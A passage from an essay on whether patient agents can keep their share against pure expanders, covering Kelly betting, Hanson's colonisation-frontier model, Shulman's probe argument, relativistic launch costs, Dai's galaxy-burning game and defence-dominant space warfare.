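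A patient agent with a linear goal can understand all this and still refuse to copy the likely survivors. It could bet 20 per cent, but it expects to achieve more by betting everything. In the long run it would probably lose everything, though in an exceptionally lucky world it would own almost everything. Cvitanić and colleagues find something similar in their economy. When growth has been extraordinarily good, nearly all consumption goes to whichever agent demands the least reward for taking risks, even if that agent vanishes in a typical future.

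A pure expander can have the same weakness as an agent with projects. If it wants the largest possible average size, its goal is also linear, and it would stake everything and almost certainly disappear. An expander that valued each doubling equally would outlast it, and so would a builder with the same attitude to risk.

### Amounts, shares and gambling

The argument for staking everything assumes that the agent cares about the amount it ends up with, and looks much weaker if the agent cares about its share instead.

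Suppose a patient agent and an expander each have 100 units and bet on separate coins, with the expander following the Kelly rule. If the patient agent follows the same rule, its average share after ten rounds is half. If it instead stakes everything each round, it ends up with nearly all their combined wealth 0.6 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average share is about 0.6 per cent. Its average wealth is four times larger than under the Kelly rule, but almost all of that comes from the rare cases where it already owns nearly everything and extra units add almost nothing to its share.

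Christiano expects most of the resources at stake to be distant stars, whose number nobody can change. If agents eventually divide the stars in proportion to their wealth, even a utilitarian who values every star equally should want a large share of the wealth, and an agent with half of it should avoid reckless bets. Patient agents therefore have a reason to copy careful rivals if the total is fixed, but they might not have one if resources were unlimited.

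A small agent, by contrast, can raise its average share by gambling. Suppose a thousand equal agents each have their own coin, and 999 of them follow the Kelly rule. The last one's average share is 0.1 per cent if it copies them. If it stakes everything for ten rounds, its average share is about 0.25 per cent, because a rare success leaves it with some 40 per cent of all wealth. So a fixed prize doesn't stop small agents from gambling, but it does make them more careful as they grow.

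Time also helps. Suppose the agent can't use more than 1,024 times what it started with. If it bets everything each round, it needs ten straight wins to reach that ceiling, which happens only 0.6 per cent of the time. With the Kelly rule, it would typically take about 344 rounds and would almost certainly reach the ceiling within a thousand. An agent with a linear goal, a ceiling and a thousand rounds should therefore bet carefully, unless rivals will take the prize first.

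### Many coins at once

The linear agent's trouble comes largely from betting everything on one coin. If it has access to a hundred independent coins, it can divide its wealth equally among them each round. It will win close to sixty of the bets, so its wealth will grow by nearly 20 per cent a round. After ten rounds it will typically have about 600 units, compared with an average of 619. With so many coins, the Kelly rule would also have it stake almost everything, so an agent that wants the highest average and one that wants to survive would bet in nearly the same way.

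The pooling is essential. Suppose the agent divides its wealth among a hundred colonies, and each stakes everything on its own coin for ten rounds without sharing winnings. The average result is still 619, but the chance that every colony goes broke is 55 per cent. To expect one survivor after fifty rounds, the agent would need to start with about 124 billion colonies.

De Long and colleagues studied investors who take too much risk because they misjudge it. They accept that any one of these investors will probably fail, but argue that a lucky few will grow fast enough to give the group a rising share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many investors. With any finite number who don't pool their results, the lucky few eventually fail too, and the group's share goes to zero.

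So whether a linear goal is a handicap depends on what the agent has to bet on. Thousands of separate mines or laboratories would let it take large risks safely, if it could move resources between them. But it can't diversify a bet on whether one theory of physics is correct, because every laboratory that relies on the theory will succeed or fail together. The same is true of a single decisive war. (An agent that is willing to bet the whole world has a further advantage, since others bear part of its losses.)

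Some agents dislike bets because they don't know the odds. Blume and Easley discuss work by Condie on investors who judge every bet by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If total output never varies, these investors can survive by refusing to trade. If it does vary, others earn the rewards for bearing the risk, and these investors vanish if their rivals know the true odds. An agent that had spent a long time thinking about how little it knew might well invest this way.

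### What the agent wants it for

An agent's discount rate, the accuracy of its beliefs and the curvature of its goal can all affect whether it keeps its share. Curvature is how quickly extra resources lose their value, and it matters most when the economy grows or offers good bets at fixed odds. None of the indexes includes what the agent wants the resources for. If a woman saving for a hospital and a man saving for a palace have the same discount rate, curvature and beliefs, they have the same chance of survival.

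Blume and Easley's 1992 paper gives each trader a rule for how much to save and what to bet on, instead of preferences. A trader whose rule makes its share of wealth grow faster on average than anyone else's ends up with everything. A trader can achieve this by saving at the highest rate and spreading its bets according to the true probabilities. A patient agent can do both as well as an agent that values only growth, until the time comes to consume.

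These models leave out some ways in which a goal's content could matter. They have only one good, so they can't represent a hospital being harder to build than a palace, and they don't include theft or fighting. A goal's content can also affect the curvature of an agent's utility function. The goal of having one library saturates once the library is built, while the goal of having happy people everywhere may be linear in resources.

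In these models, agents lose their share by following their own preferences. Ramsey's impatient household prefers to consume its wealth early, and it would choose the same plan again if someone showed it the next thousand years in advance. A patient agent would have reason to regret that plan, and it has no reason to choose it unless some of what it wants can't wait.

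## Expanding first and consuming later on a colonisation frontier

An agent that saves all its consumption for the end of a contest never consumes anything if the contest doesn't end. On a frontier there is always another unclaimed star, and an agent that pauses its expansion to consume what it has may let a rival reach the next star first.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where such a race would lead. He was writing about the search for alien civilisations, where astronomers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about how advanced societies behave. Hanson thought selection at the edge of settled space would favour something quite different from the "highly ethical and spiritual" societies that the astronomer Michael Papagiannis expected to fill the galaxy. Papagiannis thought only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive.

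### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an empty oasis, grows into a colony, and eventually launches its own seeds. Dust and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way. An empty oasis goes to whoever lands first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

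He assumes that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that the wave of colonisation spreads for a long time before it meets another. He doesn't assume that the colonists love expansion. Any who prefer building cathedrals to launching seeds fall behind, which leaves at the front those who behave in whatever way is fastest.

A colony can leave early with a few seeds, or wait, grow, and launch many. With more seeds it can attempt a longer journey, since it can afford to lose more of them. Hanson writes the average number of seeds that survive to reach the next stop as

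G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

R(s) is the amount of resources a colony can put into seeds after growing for s years, and C is the amount one seed requires. A(x) is how many seeds must set out for one to survive a journey of x light years. The time from one landing to the next is s plus the flight time. Colonists at the front choose s and x to maximise their average speed, including stops, while keeping G at 1 or more.

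At the very front, each colony leaves on average exactly one surviving successor, so G is 1. If G were below 1, the lineage would die out. If it were 2, the colonists could have left a little sooner or flown a little farther and still had one survivor, and anyone who did so would pull ahead of them.

Here is an invented example in which seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, half of them die every 10 light years, and a colony's growth slows as it uses up its oasis:

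| Wait before launch | Seeds launched | Distance that one survives | Flight time | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 8 | 30 light years | 300 years | 2.3 |
| 1,500 years | 1,024 | 100 light years | 1,000 years | 4.0 |
| 2,000 years | 16,384 | 140 light years | 1,400 years | 4.1 |
| 3,000 years | 65,536 | 160 light years | 1,600 years | 3.5 |

The best of these plans is to grow at an oasis for 2,000 years, then send out 16,384 seeds and lose all but one on the way to the next oasis. If the seeds flew only 130 light years, two would survive and the lineage would double every generation. But its average speed would be 3.9 per cent of light speed, and after a million years it would be about 1,800 light years behind a lineage that followed the best plan.

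Tougher seeds are extremely valuable in such a race. Halving the rate of loss changes the odds of survival to their square root, so if one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, one tougher seed in a million does. Halving the rate again lets one in a thousand survive. Hanson concludes that frontier colonists would value a million of the tougher seeds as much as a trillion plain ones.

Suppose that some colonists in the example use a quarter of their output for gardens. They launch 12,288 seeds instead of 16,384, which shortens each journey from 140 light years to about 136 and reduces their average speed by less than 2 per cent. Even so, they fall about 700 light years behind in a million years, and by then others have taken the best oases ahead of them.

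### Patient about the frontier

Most settled space will eventually lie far behind the front, so Hanson also asks what colonists do there, assuming that they keep their ancestors' preferences. He sets the value of landing at an oasis equal to

value here and now = G × Q × value at the next stop

where Q is the chance that a seed which survives the flight finds its target still empty. An oasis has no value in this equation except through the seeds it sends onwards. A paradise that launched nothing would be worth zero.

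Bad luck gradually moves most lineages behind the front, where many oases are already occupied. Each generation stays longer at its oasis before launching seeds and cares less about being slightly farther forward. These colonies leave more than one successor on average, so they multiply as they fall behind. But they won't accept very slow growth, and some oases stay empty. If launching seeds has used up the resources that allowed fast growth, anyone left at an oasis wants to leave as soon as possible.

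Once the wave has settled into a steady shape, the value of a landing depends only on its distance from the front. In the example, the front advances 41 light years every thousand years, so a landing a thousand years later and 41 light years farther out is worth as much as one now. A colonist would give up one certain landing today for an average of 1.01 landings a million years later, if they were about 41,000 light years farther out. Hanson calls this infinite patience. It applies only to investments whose returns keep up with the wave, because an investment that pays off at home loses value every year as the front moves away.

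Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into charcoal and ash but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

### An instruction that weighs almost nothing

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 with a story about two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives.

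Their probes would have to carry an instruction to switch to the new task. But a probe that can build copies of itself in an unfamiliar galaxy already needs a capable AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the instruction might add one part in a billion to this data, which would itself be a small part of the probe's mass. Most of the mass would be engines, fuel, shielding and factories. He therefore thinks the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days later.

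A difference of four days would hardly matter compared with the effects of meteorites, supernovae and uneven distances between stars. Even if luck typically shifted the gap between the two sides' arrival times by only a year in either direction, very little for a journey of ten billion years, the Eudaimonians would still reach 49.6 per cent of the contested galaxies first.

One reader asked whether an instruction to maximise welfare might be very hard to write. Shulman answered that choosing the instruction was a separate problem, and that a civilisation able to build such probes should be able to store whatever instruction it chose. The same reader thought the Locusts would launch more probes because the Eudaimonians would be using resources for happiness, but the Eudaimonians wouldn't do that until launching more probes had stopped being useful.

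Shulman and Hanson agree that an empty oasis goes to the first arrival. But Hanson assumes that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front, which Shulman denies. Hanson's colonists value an oasis only for the seeds it can launch, and they keep chasing the front after they have fallen behind. Shulman's colonists have another use for the oasis, and they switch to that use when the chase is no longer worthwhile. Hanson's argument also requires values to vary or mutate, while Shulman expects error-correcting codes to keep the probes' instructions almost unchanged.

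### How far the race can go

The trillionth that the Eudaimonians lose in Shulman's example is harmless only if the race ends before the Locusts catch up. The two civilisations start 10 light years apart, so each has a head start of 10 light years towards the stars on its own side. The Eudaimonians lose a trillionth of a light year for every light year they travel. If Locust probes can fly straight through the space in between, they catch up after 10 trillion light years. Beyond that distance the Locusts reach everything first and eventually surround the Eudaimonians. In an infinite universe, the Eudaimonians would keep an enormous bubble of space, but their share of the total would approach zero.

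The distance depends heavily on the size of the handicap:

| Loss of speed | Distance at which the rival catches up |
|---|---|
| 1.8 per cent (the gardeners) | About 570 light years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| One part in a trillion (the stored instruction) | 10 trillion light years |

The Locusts seem unable to catch up within the reachable universe. They would need about 10 trillion light years to do so, but Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth now can reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. The catch-up distance is about 600 times that limit, so Shulman's estimate of the handicap could be several hundred times too low without changing the result. If the two civilisations started from the same planet, though, the Eudaimonians would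 have no head start and would need luck to offset their delay.

The limit exists because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. According to Ord, distances between widely separated galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each doubling halves the distance light can cover in the next 12 billion years, measured on a map of where the galaxies are today. If space were already expanding this way, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years on that map in the first 12 billion years, then 4.3 billion, then 2.2 billion and so on, never exceeding 17.3 billion in total. The present mixture of matter and dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, lowers the limit to 16.5 billion.

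About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. If a probe is slower by one part in a trillion, the radius of the region it can reach shrinks by a trillionth and the volume by about three trillionths. With no rivals, the Eudaimonians would lose about six hundredths of one galaxy this way. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the limit.

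The same limit complicates another of Shulman's suggestions, that the probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent later. A civilisation could then start expanding before it had decided what it wanted. But if it took a billion years to decide, Ord's figures imply that its orders would never reach about a fifth of the galaxies that light could have reached at the start.

Colonies could also ask home for advice. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the outward flight, the question and the answer as each using up part of the maximum distance. If the probe flies at nearly the speed of light, each uses about the same amount, so only colonies within a third of the maximum distance could get an answer. That region contains one twenty-seventh of the reachable galaxies. Colonies farther away would need to know what to do before they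 left, or work it out for themselves.

### If the acceleration stops

Ord warns that his limit isn't settled science. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, assumes that the density of dark energy never changes. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports on DESI, a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. An analysis of its first three years of data suggests that dark energy is getting weaker, and the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans finds the result very convincing. The cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks the team has misinterpreted its data, and he is even more confident of this than the team is that the result isn't a fluke.

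*ΛCDM* (2025), a review, puts the evidence that dark energy is changing at three to four sigma when researchers combine DESI's results with other data. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma deviation about once in 370 tries and a four-sigma one about once in 16,000. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large survey don't quite fit the standard model either. But *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) covers evidence that the acceleration hasn't stopped.

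Even if dark energy weakens, the number of reachable galaxies stays limited as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord describes the possibilities using w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. In the standard model, w is −1. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach. If w stayed between −1/3 and zero, the limit would disappear. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes a model in which the acceleration has to end and light can eventually reach any galaxy.

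In a universe like that, a handicap of one part in a trillion could decide who got nearly everything. But Ord points out that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached very distant places, which might end the race first. An expanding civilisation would also eventually meet others, however rare they were, and their borders would stop its expansion. Even if those borders were a trillion light years away, they would help the Eudaimonians as much as dark energy would.

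A civilisation that plans to expand for as long as it can before making anyone happy might run out of time. If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, w, is below −1, the expansion of the universe will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. If dark energy fades enough for gravity to take over, the universe may collapse.

### Burning the last galaxies

Even with a limited frontier, the Eudaimonians might waste most of what they captured on the race. Shulman imagines colonists dismantling solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with the front. They might also turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes and send the front advice that would temporarily speed it up by one part in a trillion. The Locusts would do such things whenever they helped at all. Early on, the Eudaimonians would do the same wherever the gain was noticeable, because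 more territory would eventually mean more happy lives.

But the benefit of burning resources shrinks as the unclaimed territory runs out. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets a side claim an extra millionth of whatever is still unclaimed. That is 20,000 galaxies when 20 billion are left, but only one when a million are left, and at that point the Eudaimonians have no reason to continue. The Locusts may go on burning galaxies, but by then the two sides are competing for the last 0.005 per cent of the total. If burning a galaxy gains only a billionth of what remains, the Eudaimonians stop sooner, with 5 per cent still unclaimed.

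Shulman argues that nobody has a reason to burn the last galaxies they can reach, because there is nowhere farther to go. Whether burning resources would add much speed is a separate question of physics.

A civilisation that expanded before consuming would wait a long time, but plenty of resources would remain. Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light would get to half of the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years, and 99 per cent of them within 100 billion. New stars should still be forming then, and the smallest existing ones should burn for trillions of years. A star also radiates less than a thousandth of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could use the rest would lose very little by letting the star shine while it waited.

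### Colonists who stay behind

Hanson agreed with much of this in a comment on Shulman's post. He wrote that a group that starts with a large part of the frontier can end up with a large part of whatever nobody has burned, provided it first competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses its oases for other purposes only once they are too far behind the front to matter much there. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

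A group's initial size therefore matters a great deal. Shulman suspected that Locusts would struggle to raise support for the first launches, which would be enormously expensive, and that people would more readily support probes that eventually did something worthwhile.

Hanson directed Shulman to his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which describes the lives of colonists a million years from now. He gives his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. One assumption is that nobody coordinates the colonists. He thinks a central authority could prevent a race to colonise while the region around Earth was still growing quickly, because it could later send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who had left without permission. Once growth at home slows, the fastest colonists get too far ahead for threats or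 rewards to affect them.

Life at the front is hard, with few luxuries. Colonists who have fallen some way behind gamble, giving up a medium speed for a chance of going much faster at the risk of going much slower. If they all keep chasing the front, they leave behind wrecked seeds and abandoned colonies. But Hanson says that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front. A few colonists could give up the chase and develop the places everyone else had left. Even from only a few oases, they could send out seeds and fill the surrounding region fairly soon.

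He also assumes that a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first settlers could keep their territory indefinitely. The population behind the front would then depend on how much of the front each group had held and how often it had left settlers behind. Suppose that racers pass through 9,000 oases and leave settlers at one in a thousand, while builders pass through 1,000 and leave settlers at one in ten. The racers have settlers at 9 oases and the builders at 100. If both then spread equally fast through the empty oases around them, the builders end up with about 92 per cent of the region, although they held only 10 per cent of the front.

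This helps builders only against rivals who abandon what they capture. The racers in Hanson's model want to be at the front, whereas an agent that wants to own as much as possible would also have reason to leave settlers everywhere. Against such a pure expander, the builders would keep roughly their share of the front.

A lineage that leaves settlers too early can also lose its place at the front. Hanson says selection works only weakly against leaving settlers, but a weak effect can accumulate over a long distance. If every colony in the earlier example kept back a thousandth of its output for settlers before launching, the lineage would lose about six parts in 100,000 of its speed. A rival that started 10 light years behind would catch up after about 165,000 light years, which is farther than the width of the Milky Way but a tiny fraction of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe.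 A builder does better to launch everything useful first and then support settlers only with what the front can no longer use.

Hanson's 1998 paper allows for a second, slower wave of colonists who use what the first wave didn't want, such as slow-growing resources, but he says that neglecting these colonists is perhaps the paper's most serious gap. A wave that travels at 79 per cent of the first one's speed reaches about half as much space. If its members want long, happy lives and don't need to grow quickly, the resources left behind may be most of what they want.

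## Whether spending more resources wins and holds more territory

An expander that burns galaxies gains on its rivals only if burning more lets it win or hold more territory. If a little sunlight is enough to send probes everywhere at close to the speed of light, a patient agent can match the expander while using almost no resources. But if each extra galaxy burned wins a bit more territory, the patient agent has to use up a lot of its resources to keep up.

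### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the resources needed to launch probes at every reachable galaxy. They wanted to show that aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached Earth, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any. They assumed that people will eventually be able to automate any task and copy anything that happens in nature.

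Their plan begins by taking Mercury apart. A square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mining, and the mined material is made into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and power more mining. Dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of the material mined in the last four. Magnetic guns or lasers then launch the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can use material from an asteroid to build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, similarly grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns. Most of the rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down at its destination.

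| Braking rocket | Launch speed (% of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time the Sun needs to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they include only bright galaxies. The launch times assume that the collectors and launchers waste five-sixths of the energy. The slowest launch takes six hours, roughly one part in seven trillion of the time the Sun has left to shine. If a replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, that launch would take 11,400 years, still very little compared with a journey of billions of years.

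The probes fly straight to their targets. A distant galaxy takes longer to reach than a near one but no more energy, and nearly every reachable star is two or three launches from home. Hanson's argument relies on thousands of short hops to give selection time to work, and two or three launches would give it very little.

Speed matters up to a point. A probe launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as one launched at 50 per cent. But light could reach only about 50 per cent more galaxies than the faster probe, so an agent with no rivals would have little reason to burn much more fuel to go faster.

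### The price of going faster

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out what rivals could gain by spending more. Suppose a group has a fixed mass of resources. It makes a fraction f of this into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no waste. Bringing a mass m to speed v takes an energy of (γ − 1) × mc², where c is the speed of light and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

For each unit of mass the group starts with, it has f units of probes and (1 − f) units of fuel, which is worth (1 − f) × c². Setting the energy it needs equal to the energy it has gives (γ − 1) × f = 1 − f, so γ is simply 1/f, and

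v = c × √(1 − f²)

The last column below shows how much later than light the probes would reach a galaxy a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Fraction made into probes | Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed (% of light speed) | Delay behind light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 kg | 86.6 | 155 million years |
| 1/10 | 9 kg | 99.5 | 5 million years |
| 1/100 | 99 kg | 99.995 | 50,000 years |
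| 1/1,000 | 999 kg | 99.99995 | 500 years |

Ten times as much fuel cuts the delay to about a hundredth. An agent with no rivals would choose a fuel level near the top of the table, since 50,000 years is negligible compared with a billion. But if the first to arrive gets the galaxy, an agent that arrives after 500 years gets it before one that arrives after 50,000.

More fuel can't make a probe arbitrarily fast, because the probe has to carry the fuel for braking all the way. Even a perfect rocket must start at 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from 87 per cent of light speed, and at 20 times to stop from 99.5 per cent. Realistic engines need much more mass. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a 30-gram replicator braking from 99 per cent of light speed with a fission rocket would need a probe heavier than Jupiter.

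Dust is also dangerous at these speeds. Sandberg compares the energy of a collision with the energy that holds a diamond together. By his formula, a 30-gram probe that hit a 2.5-microgram grain would survive only below 13 per cent of light speed, while a 5-kilogram probe could survive at up to 91 per cent. An agent can build heavier probes or send more of them. Armstrong and Sandberg find that at 99 per cent of light speed, about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, so they plan for 40. Twice the distance would take about 940, because the losses compound with distance.

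Thin gas inside galaxies heats whatever flies through it. A metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster before getting that hot.

Reaching these limits would use little of the universe. The solar system has enough resources to launch the probes at 87 per cent of light speed. Sandberg calculates that an agent wanting a γ of 100 million, far beyond anything in the table, would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide, with about 100 million times the volume. The Milky Way alone contains some 250 billion stars.

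Impatience can be a mistake in such a race. A probe that leaves later but flies faster will overtake an earlier one if

delay < distance × (1/slower speed − 1/faster speed)

Over a billion light years, an agent could wait nine million years to improve its probes from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed and still arrive before one that launched at once at the lower speed. Sandberg concludes that rivals who expect better technology may all wait until there is nothing left to invent. The weaker group would do badly if everyone waited, so it might prefer to launch early and in secret.

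### When the larger group takes everything

Sandberg's formula implies that the poorer of two groups may not keep a proportional share. If both start together and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send the same probes to the same galaxies, use its extra resources to make them faster, and arrive first everywhere.

Suppose one group has 51 per cent of the resources and the other has 49, and each turns 4 units into probes. At a distance of a billion light years, the larger group arrives about 260,000 years earlier, so it takes every contested galaxy despite having only slightly more resources.

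This gives the majority a larger final share than its starting share, as Taylor's password game did. Consuming a little also loses an agent much more than in Christiano's example, where careless humans lose some influence once and then keep the rest. In Sandberg's race, a patient agent that consumed one unit out of 100 before the launch would reach those galaxies about 16,000 years after an expander that consumed nothing, and would find them all taken.

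The launch date therefore matters less than who is richer by then. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that anyone able to build collectors around the Sun with self-replicating machines could presumably use them on Earth too. The race would then begin on Earth, with everyone trying to grow their economy as fast as possible.

But the smaller group can do better if it keeps its plans secret. Say the group with 49 units aims at only half the galaxies and makes 2 units into probes instead of 4. Its probes are now faster than its rival's, so it wins that half. The larger group could do the same if it knew which half to defend, but it would have to give up some targets of its own.

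A group can also stop for fuel. Sandberg imagines a race to a star 200 light years away. One group has most of the solar system's resources, flies at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives in 240 years. The other can manage only 55 per cent and would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and then pools what it finds there for a dash, it can arrive in 214. It has to collect for at least seven years to win, and after about forty it has waited too long. (The first group could have prevented this by seizing the nearby stars itself.)

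The winner-takes-all result also disappears once both groups reach the highest speed their probes can survive. Extra resources then produce more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. If every probe has the same chance of arriving first, an agent with 99 units of resources should win 49.7 per cent of the galaxies against one with 100, instead of none. Since a single star can power launches at 99 per cent of light speed within hours, two mature rivals might well start at this limit. A patient agent that consumed a small part of its resources before the race would then win only slightly fewer galaxies.

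### More ships instead of more speed

Wei Dai doesn't think the settlement of space is close to a unit-sum game, because colonists might use up much of the resources they are competing for. In an online debate with Dai, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said his understanding was that a tiny fraction of an agent's resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so spending more wouldn't win more territory. He was not very confident, and said he hadn't looked into it seriously.

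Dai first answered that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Someone else objected that going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent of light speed gains almost nothing, and that colonies along the way would take so long to turn their stars into fuel that the frontier would have moved on. Dai accepted the point about speed, but thought an agent could still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them.

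He also questioned whether probes could fly straight across the universe. If they could travel only about ten times the typical distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would always have new targets to fight over. If colonies could convert stars directly into energy, perhaps by feeding them to small black holes, they wouldn't have to wait billions of years for the fuel.

Another participant had once thought that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy, but after studying the question put the probability at about 30 per cent. This person pointed out that Hanson's papers on the frontier never estimate how much is wasted. If colonists use only the starlight that shines during the race, the loss could be less than a millionth of the total. The missing estimate is a serious gap in the argument of "Burning the Cosmic Commons", whose title suggests that most of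 the commons is lost.

### Burning one galaxy to win another

Dai used a small game to explain his intuition. Two players each own half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy by burning parts of the first. Each wins a fraction of the new galaxy equal to its fraction of everything burned. A player that burns c while its rival burns d ends up with

0.5 − c + c/(c + d)

If a player burns slightly more, it loses one unit of resources and gains d/(c + d)² units of territory for each extra unit burned. That gain shrinks as c grows, and the player should stop when it equals 1. If both players burn the same amount, each stops at 0.25. Each then keeps a quarter of the old galaxy and wins half of the new one, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, each would have ended with almost 1.

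Dai's two players are alike, so racing makes each lose a quarter of what it could have had but leaves their shares equal. He didn't consider the case where one player is an expander that values only newly won territory. The calculations below extend his game to that case.

The expander can use its half of the old galaxy only as fuel, so it burns all 0.5. The patient player does best by burning the amount c at which 0.5/(c + 0.5)² equals 1, which is about 0.207. It wins 29 per cent of the new galaxy and keeps 0.293 of the old one, for a total of 0.586. The expander ends with 0.707, so the patient player has 45 per cent of what survives.

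The patient player could have kept its half share by copying the expander and burning everything, and each would then have ended with 0.5. But if it cares about how much it has, it does better to accept a smaller share of a larger total, which is the kind of case a critic of strategy-stealing needs.

The loss could recur in a longer race. Suppose the players compete for another new galaxy after each round, the expander always burns everything it holds, and the patient player knows how many rounds are left and wants as much as possible at the end.

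| Rounds | Patient player burns in round one | Patient player ends with | Expander ends with | Patient player's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.586 | 0.707 | 45.3% |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.619 | 0.794 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.439 | 0.672 | 0.939 | 41.7% |
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.691 | 0.993 | 41.0% |

When the game has more rounds, the patient player burns more at the start, because winning territory early leaves the expander less to burn in the next round. In a long game, it starts by copying the expander almost exactly, then gradually burns less. In the ten-round game, it burns only 0.06 in the last round.

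The patient player's share falls as the race gets longer, but it settles near 41 per cent. The expander burns everything it has won to win the next galaxy, so it never holds more than one galaxy. An expander that wanted to own as much as possible would hold back for the same reasons as the patient player, and the single-round game would then be Dai's original one, in which each player gets 0.75.

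The patient player's best reply to the expander also depends on the size of the prize. If they compete once for two or more new galaxies, the patient player does best to burn its whole half galaxy, as the expander does. It then gives up no share and loses little compared with what it wins. This fits Shulman's view that burning galaxies can be worthwhile early in a race but not near its end.

All this assumes that players win territory in proportion to the resources they burn, which Greenblatt doubts. Suppose instead that burning a thousandth of a galaxy gives a player as good a chance as burning half a galaxy. The patient player starts with half a galaxy, burns 0.001, wins half of the new galaxy and ends with 0.999. If the expander burns its whole half galaxy, it wins no more than the patient player does and ends with 0.5.

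Physics supports Greenblatt on speed, since a few hours of sunlight provide enough energy to get an agent most of the way to the speed limit. Dai's argument about extra ships is harder to dismiss. Sandberg concludes that racing for speed would waste little, except between rivals at the speed limit, who could rationally spend any amount of resources on more probes. The extra probes are worth building only if arriving in large numbers helps, so that a thousand ships could take a galaxy from a single ship that landed a year earlier.

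### Holding a galaxy

Space is defence-dominant if holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Greenblatt thinks this is about 80 per cent likely, and therefore estimates that letting expanders compete freely would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. He reasons that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources on defences, while an attacker has to send far more.

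He also gave the main objection, which is that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge. If an agent can defend itself only by doing without them, defence means giving up everything they would have produced.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, examines this in detail by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that can use all of the galaxy's energy and has every technology known physics allows.

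The attacker's first option is to combine lasers from all over its galaxy into a beam that could destroy the Earth in about a millisecond. (Millidge writes ten microseconds, but his figures imply a millisecond.) The defender would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A space habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second in those 5 million years could be a thousand times farther from its expected position than the Earth is from the Sun.

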